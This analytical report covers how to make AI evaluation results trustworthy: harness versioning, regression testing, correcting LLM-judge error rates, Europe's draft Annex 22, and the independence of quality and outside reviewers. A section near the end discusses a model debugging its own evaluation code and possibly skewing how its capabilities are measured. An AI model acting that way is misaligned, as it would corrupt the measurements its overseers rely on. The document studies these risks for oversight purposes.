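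ARC Prize's paper on ARC-AGI-3 gave the best launch score of any frontier model as 0.37% in its March 2026 version and 0.50% in the April revision. The first score was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's and the second was Claude Opus 4.6's, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the revision on either model. Measuring that would require both models' scores from both versions.

The difference is tiny compared with GPT-6 Astra's later 62.7%, but it matters when progress is described as a ratio. Astra's score is about 170 times the first figure and 125 times the second. It would be safer to report the scores themselves, with the version of the paper.

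### Version numbers and stored runs

LM Eval keeps a version number for each task so users can see whether two scores came from the same definition. The project's early release notes, as copied in Safety's *Lm-eval*, list a bug fix to BBH, a group of reasoning tasks, followed by an increase in its version number. They also list a fix to how the harness prints these numbers.

A task's version number doesn't cover the code that tasks share. In version 0.4.0 of the harness, a bug in how it handled stop sequences sometimes cut off models' replies too early. Version 0.4.1 fixed the bug, and the fix could change a task's score even if nobody had changed the task's definition. According to the release notes for that fix, the maintainers also restricted which versions of two outside libraries the harness would accept. A report therefore needs to give the versions of the harness and its main dependencies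 as well as the task's version.

Version numbers help readers notice that two scores aren't comparable, but repairing the comparison requires records of the runs. Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a *rollout card* with each result. A *rollout* is the full record of one attempt at a task, including what the model received, what it did, what the environment returned and how the attempt ended. The card adds the rules used to score these records and a *drops manifest*, which lists what each score left out.

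Their audit of 50 popular code repositories suggests that the manifest would fill a gap. None of the 50 reported the number of failed, errored or skipped attempts next to the main score. Most dropped such attempts without any visible count, and others included them in the score. A team that inherits such a score can't tell whether a new harness is better or merely drops different attempts.

Evaluators can also use stored runs to answer questions that nobody asked at the time. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed one safety project's released records and found that 20.6% of the responses the project had certified as safe came with forbidden tool calls. But full records can contain private data or dangerous instructions, and a developer would have good reason not to publish them for a test of hazardous knowledge. The proposal allows for this, since a card can list which parts are missing and why.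 The developer could keep the complete records for its own re-scoring and give outside checkers restricted access.

*EveryEvalEver*, a project led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, requires much less. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a standard record with four blocks: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and how to interpret the score. Including the model's reply to each prompt is optional. Conversion tools already exist for HELM, LM Eval and Inspect.

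The project's most useful rule for change control is that nobody can delete a record or quietly overwrite it. If two results for the same model conflict, both stay visible. A corrected score appears beside the old one with its own settings, and someone who finds the old figure in a paper can trace its origin.

The short record's weakness is that contributors may leave fields blank. In the results collected so far, model providers named the platform that served their model only 2% of the time, and gave settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. A blank field makes the omission obvious, but readers still can't tell whether two scores are comparable. The short record is realistic for results that other people have already published, but for a score that supports a safety decision, a developer should keep something closer to a rollout card.

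### When the code changes every week

A developer might object that change control suits a factory whose software changes twice a year, but that an evaluation team with new code every week would never finish revalidating. METR's experience makes this sound plausible. One time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspected cheating.

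Most code changes don't need a new evaluation, and automated *regression tests* can identify the ones that do. A regression test repeats an old case after each change and reports any difference. For a harness, the most useful cases follow the order of the pipeline. The first step is to compare the requests the harness would send to the model with saved copies. If the text and settings are identical, the change hasn't altered what the model receives. The test then runs the scorer on stored outputs and compares every mark with the stored one. Finally, it recalculates the final result from the stored marks and checks that it hasn't changed.

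Agents are harder to test in this way because each request depends on the model's previous reply. The team can replace the model with a small program that plays back stored replies and compare the whole sequence of requests and tool results. These tests don't use the model, so they can run on every code change. If only the scorer's marks differ, the team re-scores. If the requests differ, the team has to decide whether the change is worth an overlap run.

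This is compatible with FDA's guidance for devices, which accepts continuous monitoring of performance as one way to keep software in a validated state.

Regression tests detect changes rather than errors, which is a serious limitation. If the old parser rejected "$18", the saved mark for that answer is "wrong", and the test will fail when somebody fixes the parser. Some of the cases therefore need marks that experts have agreed on, like the 59 known answers in the earlier example. Replaying stored replies also won't reveal that a new container is slower or has less memory, so the team still needs a small live run after changes to the environment. A new model may write in a style that none of the stored outputs contains, so each new model needs fresh test cases, even if the code hasn't changed.

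The team can also avoid some work by skipping some updates. The training dashboard could follow the latest version of the harness while the threshold test uses a fixed version that changes only on planned dates, after an overlap run. Security fixes are the exception, since a team about to test an agent can't wait a quarter to close a hole in its sandbox. It would have to apply the fix, run the regression tests that day, and do the overlap run before comparing the new scores with the old.

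## Validating scorers that are random or are themselves language models

Regression tests on stored outputs work because a parser gives the same mark every time it reads the same reply. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a test that expects one exact output may fail even though nothing is wrong. Every evaluation has this problem with the model it tests, and a harness that uses a language model as a judge also has it in the scorer.

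Drug laboratories already validate procedures whose results vary. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) gives the example of a potency test on living cells, which nobody expects to return the same number twice. The laboratory sets limits for the test's performance in advance and keeps checking that it stays within them. An evaluation team can do the same, but it first has to find out where the variation in its scores comes from.

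### Sampling, rounding and the judge

The most familiar source of randomness is *sampling* by the tested model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

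Replies can still differ at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding the last two first gives 0.6. An inference server may add numbers in a different order depending on its hardware or on how many requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

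Xu and Chen measured this effect at temperature zero, with inference software set so that the grouping of requests should not affect the replies. On a second GPU, 58% of the token sequences from one small model changed, but the study's conclusions stayed the same. On the same kind of GPU, another model's extracted answers and marks matched those from an earlier study on all 799 test questions. Wording can therefore change often without changing the score, at least when the answer is short. An agent that takes hundreds of steps might be more sensitive, since a different command early on can change everything it does after that.

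Sampling and rounding in the judge add variation to the scores. A team can measure this variation by running the judge several times on the same stored replies, since any difference must then come from the judge. To measure the variation from serving, the team can rerun the tested model at temperature zero and compare the replies. Rerunning it at the normal temperature then shows the combined effect of serving and sampling.

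### Repeatability and intermediate precision

Laboratories call the scatter between repeats under the same conditions *repeatability*. *Intermediate precision* is the wider scatter across different days, analysts and equipment.

If $s_r$ is the standard deviation between a benchmark's runs on the same day and $s_d$ is the extra standard deviation between days, a single run has a standard deviation of

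$$\sqrt{s_r^2+s_d^2}.$$

With standard deviations of 1.0 point within a day and 1.5 points between days, a single run has a total standard deviation of 1.8 points. The average of ten runs from one afternoon still has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, because all ten share whatever was unusual about that day. Estimating the error from the scatter among those runs would give only 0.3 points. Spreading the ten runs over five days, two per day, would reduce the standard deviation of the average to 0.7 points.

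Repeated runs also can't make up for a small number of tasks. Suppose a model makes $K$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks, and $p_i$ is its chance of solving task $i$. The standard error of the overall pass rate is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nK}}.$$

A model's score varies with the choice of tasks and with chance on each attempt. Running more attempts per task reduces only the variation due to chance.

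In the earlier example of 200 dangerous tasks, the model solved 28%. If $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ and $\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$ are both about 0.10, one attempt at each task gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Five attempts at each task reduce it to 2.4 points, and no number of attempts would reduce it below 2.2. A team that treated five attempts at each of the 200 tasks as 1,000 independent results would report 1.4 points, which is much too small. The safe method is to average the attempts at each task, take the standard deviation of those 200 averages, and divide it by $\sqrt{200}$.

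The right error bar also depends on the intended use. If the developer's policy refers only to these 200 tasks, not to dangerous tasks of this kind in general, the first term drops out and five attempts give a standard error of 1.0 point.

Precise results can still be wrong. A team might have the judge give five verdicts on each reply and take the majority. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. But if the judge gets the same replies wrong every time, taking the majority won't reduce the error rate.

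### The judge as a classifier

A team needs replies with trustworthy labels to find out how often a judge is wrong. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for help that its developer forbids it to give, and a judge flags each reply that gives real help. The judge flags 80 replies, or 8%. Experts then label a separate set of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts.

*Sensitivity* is the share of violations, according to the experts' labels, that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unflagged. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between them. If only 3.5% of replies are violations, a judge that never flags anything is 96.5% accurate.

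Xu and Chen found a similar problem when they tested automatically tuned harnesses on a benchmark about aging. Two of the harnesses raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 34 points, to about 54%, but giving the best constant answer to every question without reading it also scored about 54%. On one task, the model answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time under both harnesses. A team that tunes a judge's prompt for overall agreement with experts could likewise end up with a judge that mostly gives the most common verdict.

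In a later experiment, Xu and Chen tuned prompts on question sets whose answers were split either 80:20 or evenly. In all four comparisons, prompts tuned on the 80:20 sets found fewer of the rarer answers. Xu and Chen treat these results as descriptive only. Still, it seems sensible to tune a judge on roughly equal numbers of violations and acceptable replies, or at least to check its error rate on each.

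Once the team knows the judge's sensitivity ($Se$) and specificity ($Sp$), it can correct the observed rate by turning around Gupta and Joshi's formula for scorer errors:

$$\text{true}=\frac{\text{observed}+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate in the example is

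$$\frac{0.08+0.95-1}{0.90+0.95-1}=\frac{0.03}{0.85}\approx3.5\%.$$

About 35 of the 1,000 replies are violations, and the judge catches 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 965 acceptable replies. More than half of its flags are therefore false alarms, even though it correctly passes about 95% of the acceptable replies.

Now suppose the judge's provider releases an update that raises its specificity to 0.97. The tested model hasn't changed, but the observed rate, which is made up of caught violations and false alarms, falls to

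$$0.035\times0.90+0.965\times0.03\approx6.1\%.$$

A developer that switched judges between two reports could announce that harmful replies had fallen by almost a quarter, even though the corrected rate would be 3.5% in both.

The correction fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags violations and acceptable replies at the same rate. It can also give an impossible rate, such as the −1.2% it would return if the judge had flagged only 4% of the replies. The true rate may then be close to zero, but the team should also check whether the specificity of 0.95 still applies to these replies.

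### Uncertainty in the correction

The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a limited number of labels. If the experts labeled $m_1$ violations and $m_0$ acceptable replies, and the judge marked $n$ replies in the evaluation, the standard error of the true rate $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{t^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-t)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}},$$

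where $r$ is the observed rate. Take 100 labeled violations, of which the judge caught 90, and 200 acceptable replies, of which it passed 190. The standard error is then 2.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 7.5%.

Running the evaluation on 10,000 replies would barely reduce the standard error, to 1.8 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because nearly all the replies are acceptable and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects every one of them. With 2,000 labeled acceptable replies, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points and the interval would run from 1.3% to 5.8%. When violations are rare, labeling more acceptable replies reduces the uncertainty more than labeling more violations, even though teams naturally want to collect violations.

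If the team only needs the rate for one evaluation, experts can instead read all 80 flagged replies and a random sample of the 920 others. If they confirm 32 of the flags and find no violations among 200 unflagged replies, the 95% upper limit for violations among unflagged replies is about 1.5%, or 14 of the 920. The total is then between 32 and 46, so the rate for these 1,000 replies is between 3.2% and 4.6%. This method takes 280 labels instead of 300 and gives a much narrower range. But the experts have to repeat the work for the next model, whereas a team can reuse estimates of sensitivity and specificity if it has good reason to think they still hold.

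Both methods assume that the labels are right, but experts often disagree about whether a vague or partly useful answer counts as help. Suppose they are split on six of the ten replies that were labeled acceptable but flagged by the judge. If those six were really violations, the judge's specificity would be 190 out of 194 and its sensitivity 96 out of 106. Changing those six labels out of 300 would raise the corrected rate from 3.5% to 6.7%.

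It's better to find out why the experts disagreed on the six cases than to have a third expert settle them, because a majority vote may only hide the ambiguity. If the criterion is unclear, the team can rewrite it, have the experts label the disputed replies again, and give the judge the new wording. If the disagreement remains, the team can report the rate under both readings, so that readers can see whether the dispute affects the safety decision.

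### When a judge treats some models differently

The same judge may have different error rates on different models' replies. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), a column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a similar failure at a European drug company. The company had built an AI tool to rate the risk of *deviations* (departures from approved manufacturing procedures). Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all.

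Then a periodic review compared several months of ratings by site. At one site, every deviation had received a low or medium rating. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It rated incidents low, or medium at most, when their descriptions lacked words like "sterile". Some of those deviations should have been rated high risk. This is only one case, and Bhandari gives no figures for the tool's accuracy, but it shows how a classifier can fail on a whole group of inputs without any single rating looking wrong.

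An evaluation judge could fail in the same way if its developers tuned it on replies from one family of models. It might flag a dangerous answer written as numbered steps but miss the same content in a story or a block of code. A judge may also score replies from its own model or a closely related one more leniently, because those replies share its style and perhaps its gaps in knowledge.

Suppose two models both break the rules in 10% of their replies. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for the model unrelated to it and 0.70 for the related one. It flags 13.5% of the unrelated model's replies and 11.5% of the related model's. Correcting both rates with the average sensitivity of 0.80 gives estimates of 11.3% and 8.7%, which widens the false gap from 2.0 points to 2.7. The team therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for each model, or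 at least for each family, before it uses the correction to compare them.

Averaging agreement over all replies can hide such problems, as it did with the judge that gave every criterion a 3. A table comparing the judge's verdicts with the experts' labels, with one row for each possible verdict, would have shown that fault immediately.

Error rates also drift, because the judge may change or the tested models may start writing in a way that the judge handles less well. To detect changes in the judge, the team can rerun it on a fixed set of stored replies and read every reply whose verdict has changed. The set has to be fairly large. If specificity rose from 0.95 to 0.97, false alarms on 1,000 acceptable replies would fall from about 50 to 30, which would be easy to notice. On 100 acceptable replies, they would fall from about five to three, which could easily be chance.

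A fixed set can't reveal the other kind of drift, so experts also have to label fresh replies from each new model.

### Europe's draft rules for AI in medicine manufacturing

European regulators have had to decide whether drug makers may use such models at all. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence and the revision of Annex 11. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers AI models used to manufacture medicines and their active ingredients. It applies to models that learned their function from data and that companies use in *critical applications*, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

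For critical GMP applications, the draft allows only models that are *static*, so that they don't go on learning during use, and *deterministic*, so that identical inputs produce identical outputs. It concludes from this that generative AI and large language models "should not be used" in these applications. A company may use them for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

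A team could make a judge static by freezing its weights. It might also make the judge close to deterministic by setting the temperature to zero and always using the same hardware and software. This would weaken the reason for the exclusion, but the judge would still be a language model, which the draft explicitly excludes.

Determinism is also a rather poor guide to whether a judge is fit for use. A deterministic judge that misses one kind of violation will miss it every time, while a judge whose verdicts vary may have error rates that the team has measured and can correct. Determinism does make a fault easier to reproduce and fix.

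The rest of the draft is useful for judges despite the exclusion. It lists sensitivity and specificity among its suitable test metrics. The table applies some of the draft's main requirements to a judge. Drapeau raises several of the same difficulties about language models in drug manufacturing.

| Requirement in the draft | What a team would do for a judge | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the intended use and all common and rare inputs | State which replies the judge marks and which decision depends on them | New models write in new ways |
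| Approve acceptance criteria before testing | Set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for each group of replies | Rare violations are hard to collect |
| Perform at least as well as the process being replaced | Match the accuracy of human markers | Few organizations have measured it |
| Keep test data separate from development | Label new replies after the prompt is final | Users can't inspect the judge's training data |
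| Record what contributed to each decision | Record the passages behind each verdict | The judge's explanation may not show how it reached the verdict |
| Consider an "undecided" result when confidence is low | Send doubtful replies to a person | A wrong verdict can have a high probability |
| Control changes to the model | Fix the judge's version and test it regularly | The vendor may change a hosted model |

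Acceptance criteria are easy to set too loosely. A team that requires a sensitivity of at least 0.85 might accept a judge that catches 90 of 100 violations, but the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, so the true sensitivity could be below the minimum. The draft calls for enough test data to calculate each metric "with adequate statistical confidence", and this applies to every subgroup as well as the total, so a team with five model families would need five times as many labels.

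The section on independent test data is the strictest. Developers should never have had access to the test data, and no copies should exist outside a controlled repository. The company also records how many times it has used the data. If separate staff aren't available, someone who may have seen the test data should work on the model only with a colleague who hasn't.

For a judge, development includes writing the prompt. A team that revises its prompt until the judge agrees with 300 expert labels has used those labels for development, and its final agreement rate will probably be too high. The team needs new labels for the test, just as the programmer in the earlier example needed new known answers after fixing the parser. The draft also advises against using generative AI to produce test data or labels without full justification. An evaluation team that checks its judge against labels from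 a stronger language model would need to give that justification under this clause, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

Drapeau thinks a team can't prove that its test data is independent of the underlying model's training data when the model comes from an outside vendor. This is a serious problem for a judge tested on replies from a public benchmark, because its training data may include those replies and their correct marks. Fresh replies with private labels greatly reduce the risk, even though the team still can't inspect the training data.

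### Industry's objections and the workshop

During the consultation, ISPE, the society behind GAMP 5, objected to a ban on probabilistic models and language models in critical applications. ISPE (2025) argues that a ban would hold back innovation, and that companies should be free to use these models if they can justify it by the risk. It also considers the division into critical and non-critical uses too crude, and points to ICH guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality.

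ISPE also objects that the draft never explains what makes an impact "direct", so cautious companies might treat almost everything as critical. This complaint seems justified, because the exclusion depends on that word.

Sensitivity and specificity don't suit a model that writes text instead of sorting things into classes, so ISPE suggests other measures. One is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. A judge that gives a reply a 90% chance of being a violation scores 0.01 if it is one and 0.81 if it isn't, so lower scores are better. The measure would suit a judge that reports probabilities, and it would penalize confident mistakes much more than less confident ones.

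Other objections concern the level of detail. ISPE wants the annex to state what companies should achieve, not how. On test data, it would keep the principle of independence but cut much of the procedure, which it says may be very difficult to apply. This objection is less convincing, at least for AI evaluation, because a busy team that agrees test data should be independent may still tune its judge on the labels unless a rule limits who can see them.

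ISPE's GAMP guide on artificial intelligence, also from 2025, extends the life-cycle approach of GAMP 5 to systems that contain AI. A company that followed the guide would still have to meet whatever the final annex requires.

Ib Alstrup, a Danish inspector who leads the drafting, described three options at an ISPE conference in December 2025, according to a summary by McGhee (2026) in *Innovation and Regulation*. Regulators could keep the ban, allow language models with human review, or allow them with technical safeguards, which the industry calls *guardrails*. Alstrup doubted that people can review large volumes of AI output effectively, because they become less vigilant when the output is usually right. He also said the group might replace the word "critical" with a description of high-impact uses in which an error would probably go undetected. The summary is not an official statement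 of the regulators' position.

By spring 2026 the inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was considering a more basic change, which was to stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and look instead at their effect on product quality and patient safety, and at how a company can reduce the risk. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the group, discussed the change in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, an interview with O'Connell (2026).

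EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it privately on the second. EMA asked the experts how well guardrails can prevent or detect invented data, and how companies could keep them effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

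EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry associations. Three went to the European drug makers' federation EFPIA, two to the Parenteral Drug Association, and the longest, on validation and life-cycle management, to ISPE. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, so the agenda doesn't show everything the drafting group heard. But the companies that want to use these models had a large part in presenting the evidence on whether the models can be used safely.

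The final text is due soon, but its timing is unclear. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments and expected a final document by the end of the year. (McGhee gives 5,600 comments, which may include those on the two other documents in the same consultation.) EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission, a step before publication. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November. The working group had a meeting planned for 25 and 26 November. Until a new version appears, the regulators' published position is still to exclude language models, though the final text may drop that exclusion.

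FDA has taken a different approach. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports on an April 2026 warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI to write specifications and production records. FDA told the company that an authorized person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent, though it didn't object to the use of AI as such. The article notes that this doesn't settle how much review is enough. For a language-model judge, the amount of review could vary enormously, since "output" might mean each of 1,000 verdicts or only the final percentage.

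### Would a judge at a safety threshold be a critical use?

Annex 22 will apply to medicines, so AI developers don't have to ask this question, but it is still a good test of how much they should trust a judge. Suppose a policy requires stronger safeguards if at least 5% of a model's replies give forbidden help, and a judge decides which replies do.

This would almost certainly count as critical under the draft's definition. A wrong rate could lead the developer to release a model without safeguards it needs, the equivalent of a direct impact on patient safety. The judge's verdicts are also the data used to make the release decision. Alstrup's alternative wording gives the same result, because the impact is high and a release committee that sees only the percentage is unlikely to detect an error.

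A reasonable argument for being less strict than the draft is that language models are easier to defend for estimating a rate than for making individual decisions. A model that accepts or rejects individual batches of a medicine can send a bad batch to patients with a single mistake, and knowing its average error rate doesn't undo that mistake. But when a judge scores 1,000 replies, the developer needs only the overall rate, and if the judge's error rates are known and stable, the correction removes their effect on average.

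This argument depends on the error rates being known and stable for the new model, and they are least certain when a model is much better than its predecessors or writes differently. The argument also doesn't help when a single violation matters. If the policy required added safeguards whenever a model gave even one complete set of instructions for a weapon, each missed reply could change the decision, which would make the case much closer to that of the medicine batch.

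A ban would be more practical for small evaluations than for large ones. Experts could mark all the answers to a 200-task test in a few days, so a developer has little excuse for leaving a threshold decision on such a test to a judge. But experts could not read a million conversations, so in large evaluations the judge would need to do most of the sorting, with people checking enough of it to support the decision.

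For the models it covers, the draft annex lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the company then has to define that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the reviewer's training and consistency. Human review needs testing too, because people at Bhandari's client approved every rating and still missed the pattern at the packaging site. Drapeau suggests checking whether reviewers can detect specific known failures under realistic time pressure. For a judge, the team could mix verdicts it knows are wrong into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch.

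In the example, correcting the judge's 8% gave an estimate of 3.5%, but the interval reached about 7.5%, so the developer couldn't say with confidence that the model was below the 5% threshold. After experts read all the flagged replies and 200 of the others, the upper limit fell to 4.6%, which would support the claim for these 1,000 replies. If the experts had found even one violation among the 200, the limit would have been about 5.4%, and the developer would have had to read more replies or add the safeguards.

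## Separating those who build evaluations from those who check them

The people who decide whether an estimate is good enough may also have written the scorer and promised the release date, and reading more replies or adding safeguards can delay the release. The sample validation record for the 25% threshold ends with a line for an approval signature but doesn't specify who should sign. In a drug company, the *quality unit* would sign. This group has the authority to approve or reject results and is independent of the people who produced them.

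### What the rules require

US regulations describe two such units, with different powers. For drug manufacturing, eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (21 CFR 211.22) gives the unit authority to approve or reject every ingredient, container, label and finished product, including products that another company makes under contract. The unit also approves or rejects any procedure that affects the drug's quality, and it reviews production records to make sure that no errors occurred or that any errors were fully investigated.

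The section doesn't use the word "independent". The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines the unit as "any person or organizational element designated by the firm", so it could be one employee. FDA expects more. According to *Pharmaceutical Quality Assurance*, a summary by the consultancy The FDA Group, the unit should remain independent of product and process development.

Laboratories that run safety studies on animals or cells follow 21 CFR 58.35 (reproduced by FindLaw). Their quality assurance unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct the study. The unit inspects the study in progress, reports problems to management, checks the final report against the raw data, and signs a statement giving its inspection dates. But the rule gives it no power to reject the study. eCFR's *Quality assurance unit*, a parallel rule under Title 40, has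 the same independence requirement.

A manufacturer's quality unit can therefore block a product, while a laboratory's can only report what it finds. An AI developer that wanted a quality unit would have to decide separately how much power to give it and how independent to make it.

Independence can mean several things. *Independence of person* means nobody checks their own work. The laboratory rule requires this only "for any given study", so a scientist who runs one study could audit another. *Independence of reporting line* means the checker's manager isn't responsible for delivering the result on time, which makes it easier for the checker to report bad news. *Independence of organization* means the checker works for a different organization, which helps when everyone at the company would benefit from the same mistake.

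### How quality units fail

After an inspection, FDA may send a firm a warning letter about serious violations. These letters describe quality unit failures in detail, but they can't show how often such failures occur, because FDA writes them only to firms where it has found problems.

FDA's *Jiangsu Kerbio Medical Technology Group Co* (2025) is a letter to a Chinese laboratory that tests medical devices on animals. FDA reviewed 63 studies from 2023 and 2024. Every final report included a signed statement that the quality assurance unit had audited the protocol, the raw data and the report. The laboratory had a record of a raw-data audit for only three of the studies. One draft report already contained the statement that the unit had audited it.

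The raw data needed an audit. According to the records, one person shaved three rabbits for one study and weighed three rabbits for another at the same time, 17:19. An FDA investigator also watched an employee fill in observations and weights for an ongoing study from as long as 26 days earlier. The quality assurance unit had found none of the irregularities that FDA found.

An approval signature on an AI validation record would be equally weak evidence if nothing showed what the signer had checked. The record should therefore list the transcripts the signer read and the scores they recalculated.

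The final report also has to match the data. In May 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to HealthPartners Neuroscience Center in Minnesota (Vaibhavi M., 2026, *HealthPartners Neuroscience Center Receives FDA Warning Letter Over GLP Mixture Uniformity Failures*). RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* reports that a study report left out the deaths of two male rats and that the quality assurance unit did not properly compare the report with the raw data. A checker at an AI developer could make the same comparison by recalculating the published score from the stored marks and accounting for every missing task.

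Other quality units lack authority or staff. FDA's *Signature Formulations, LLC* (2026) concerns an Arizona company that made children's toothpaste on equipment it also used for products containing potent ingredients. In December 2025 the company recalled one lot each of toothpaste and mouthwash because of possible hormone contamination. FDA found that the quality unit was "not enabled to exercise proper authority", had not adequately carried out its responsibilities, or both. It asked the company for a plan to give the unit authority and resources. FDA had cited similar violations in 2018, and an inspection in November 2023 led to a citation for "lack of quality control unit", according to RegDataLab's *Signature Formulations, LLC*. Setting up a quality unit won't achieve much if the executives who control its budget don't want it to stop anything.

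In another case, someone outside a company's quality unit released a batch of lidocaine cream after approving its manufacturing and quality control records, according to an inspection report quoted by FDAnews. The company's written procedure didn't mention the unit's authority to approve or reject batches. An engineer who writes a parser, signs its validation record and sends the score to the release committee would be in much the same position.

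### When a model helps to build its own test

AI developers have an additional problem because the model being evaluated can help build its own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results and fix issues under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how its capabilities are measured.

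Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It believed its training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. But some of the evaluations that looked for them may have run on software the model had helped to repair, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card, argues that Anthropic acknowledged this circularity without resolving it.

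A model could distort the test without bad intentions. If it writes a parser, it will probably try the parser on answers in the format it would use itself. Some of the agents Yin and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake.

Anthropic also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the April letter about AI from the previous section, describes an extreme case. The firm had not reviewed the documents that its AI agents wrote. When investigators pointed out that it hadn't validated its manufacturing process before selling the products, the firm replied that the AI agent had never told it about the requirement. A reviewer of a model's changes to a harness could likewise approve every line and still overlook a missing check, such as a count of empty replies.

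Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings for its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development they do. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic noted this and reported that Claude "led" 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic could measure the models' errors by having people rate a sample of the same work. Outsiders have little to compare the index with. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

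In his review *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims that most of the Opus 4.6 system card is Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision. This is his impression rather than a count, and Anthropic also used expert trials, outside testers and a staff survey. His complaint that outside testers had only days to work is more persuasive.

### Internal teams, outside evaluators and government laboratories

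According to the Opus 4.6 system card, specialist teams evaluate the model and write a report, which Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team independently reviews and critiques. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO then decide which safety level applies. The reviewing team therefore resembles a laboratory's quality assurance unit, which can object to work but has no power to reject it.

An internal team is well placed to find a broken parser because it can read every transcript before release, but it is less able to resist a conclusion that the whole company wants. For Opus 4.6, the automated tests could no longer clearly rule out the next level of research ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher.

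In a later outside review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had mistakenly counted one missing survey response as negative. Harness developers face the same kind of choice about how to count missing replies. The survey covered 16 people, so one response was about 6% of the total. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, so outside review can lead to corrections even if the reviewer has no power to demand them.

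In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

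METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. The October reports described OpenAI as still negotiating access. Reuters reported that week that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

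Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks get whole teams. Six people can't review everything, but they could thoroughly check the harness behind one important threshold. A more serious difference is that bank examiners have legal authority. METR's published terms cover access and publication, so its main influence over a release is the threat of an embarrassing report.

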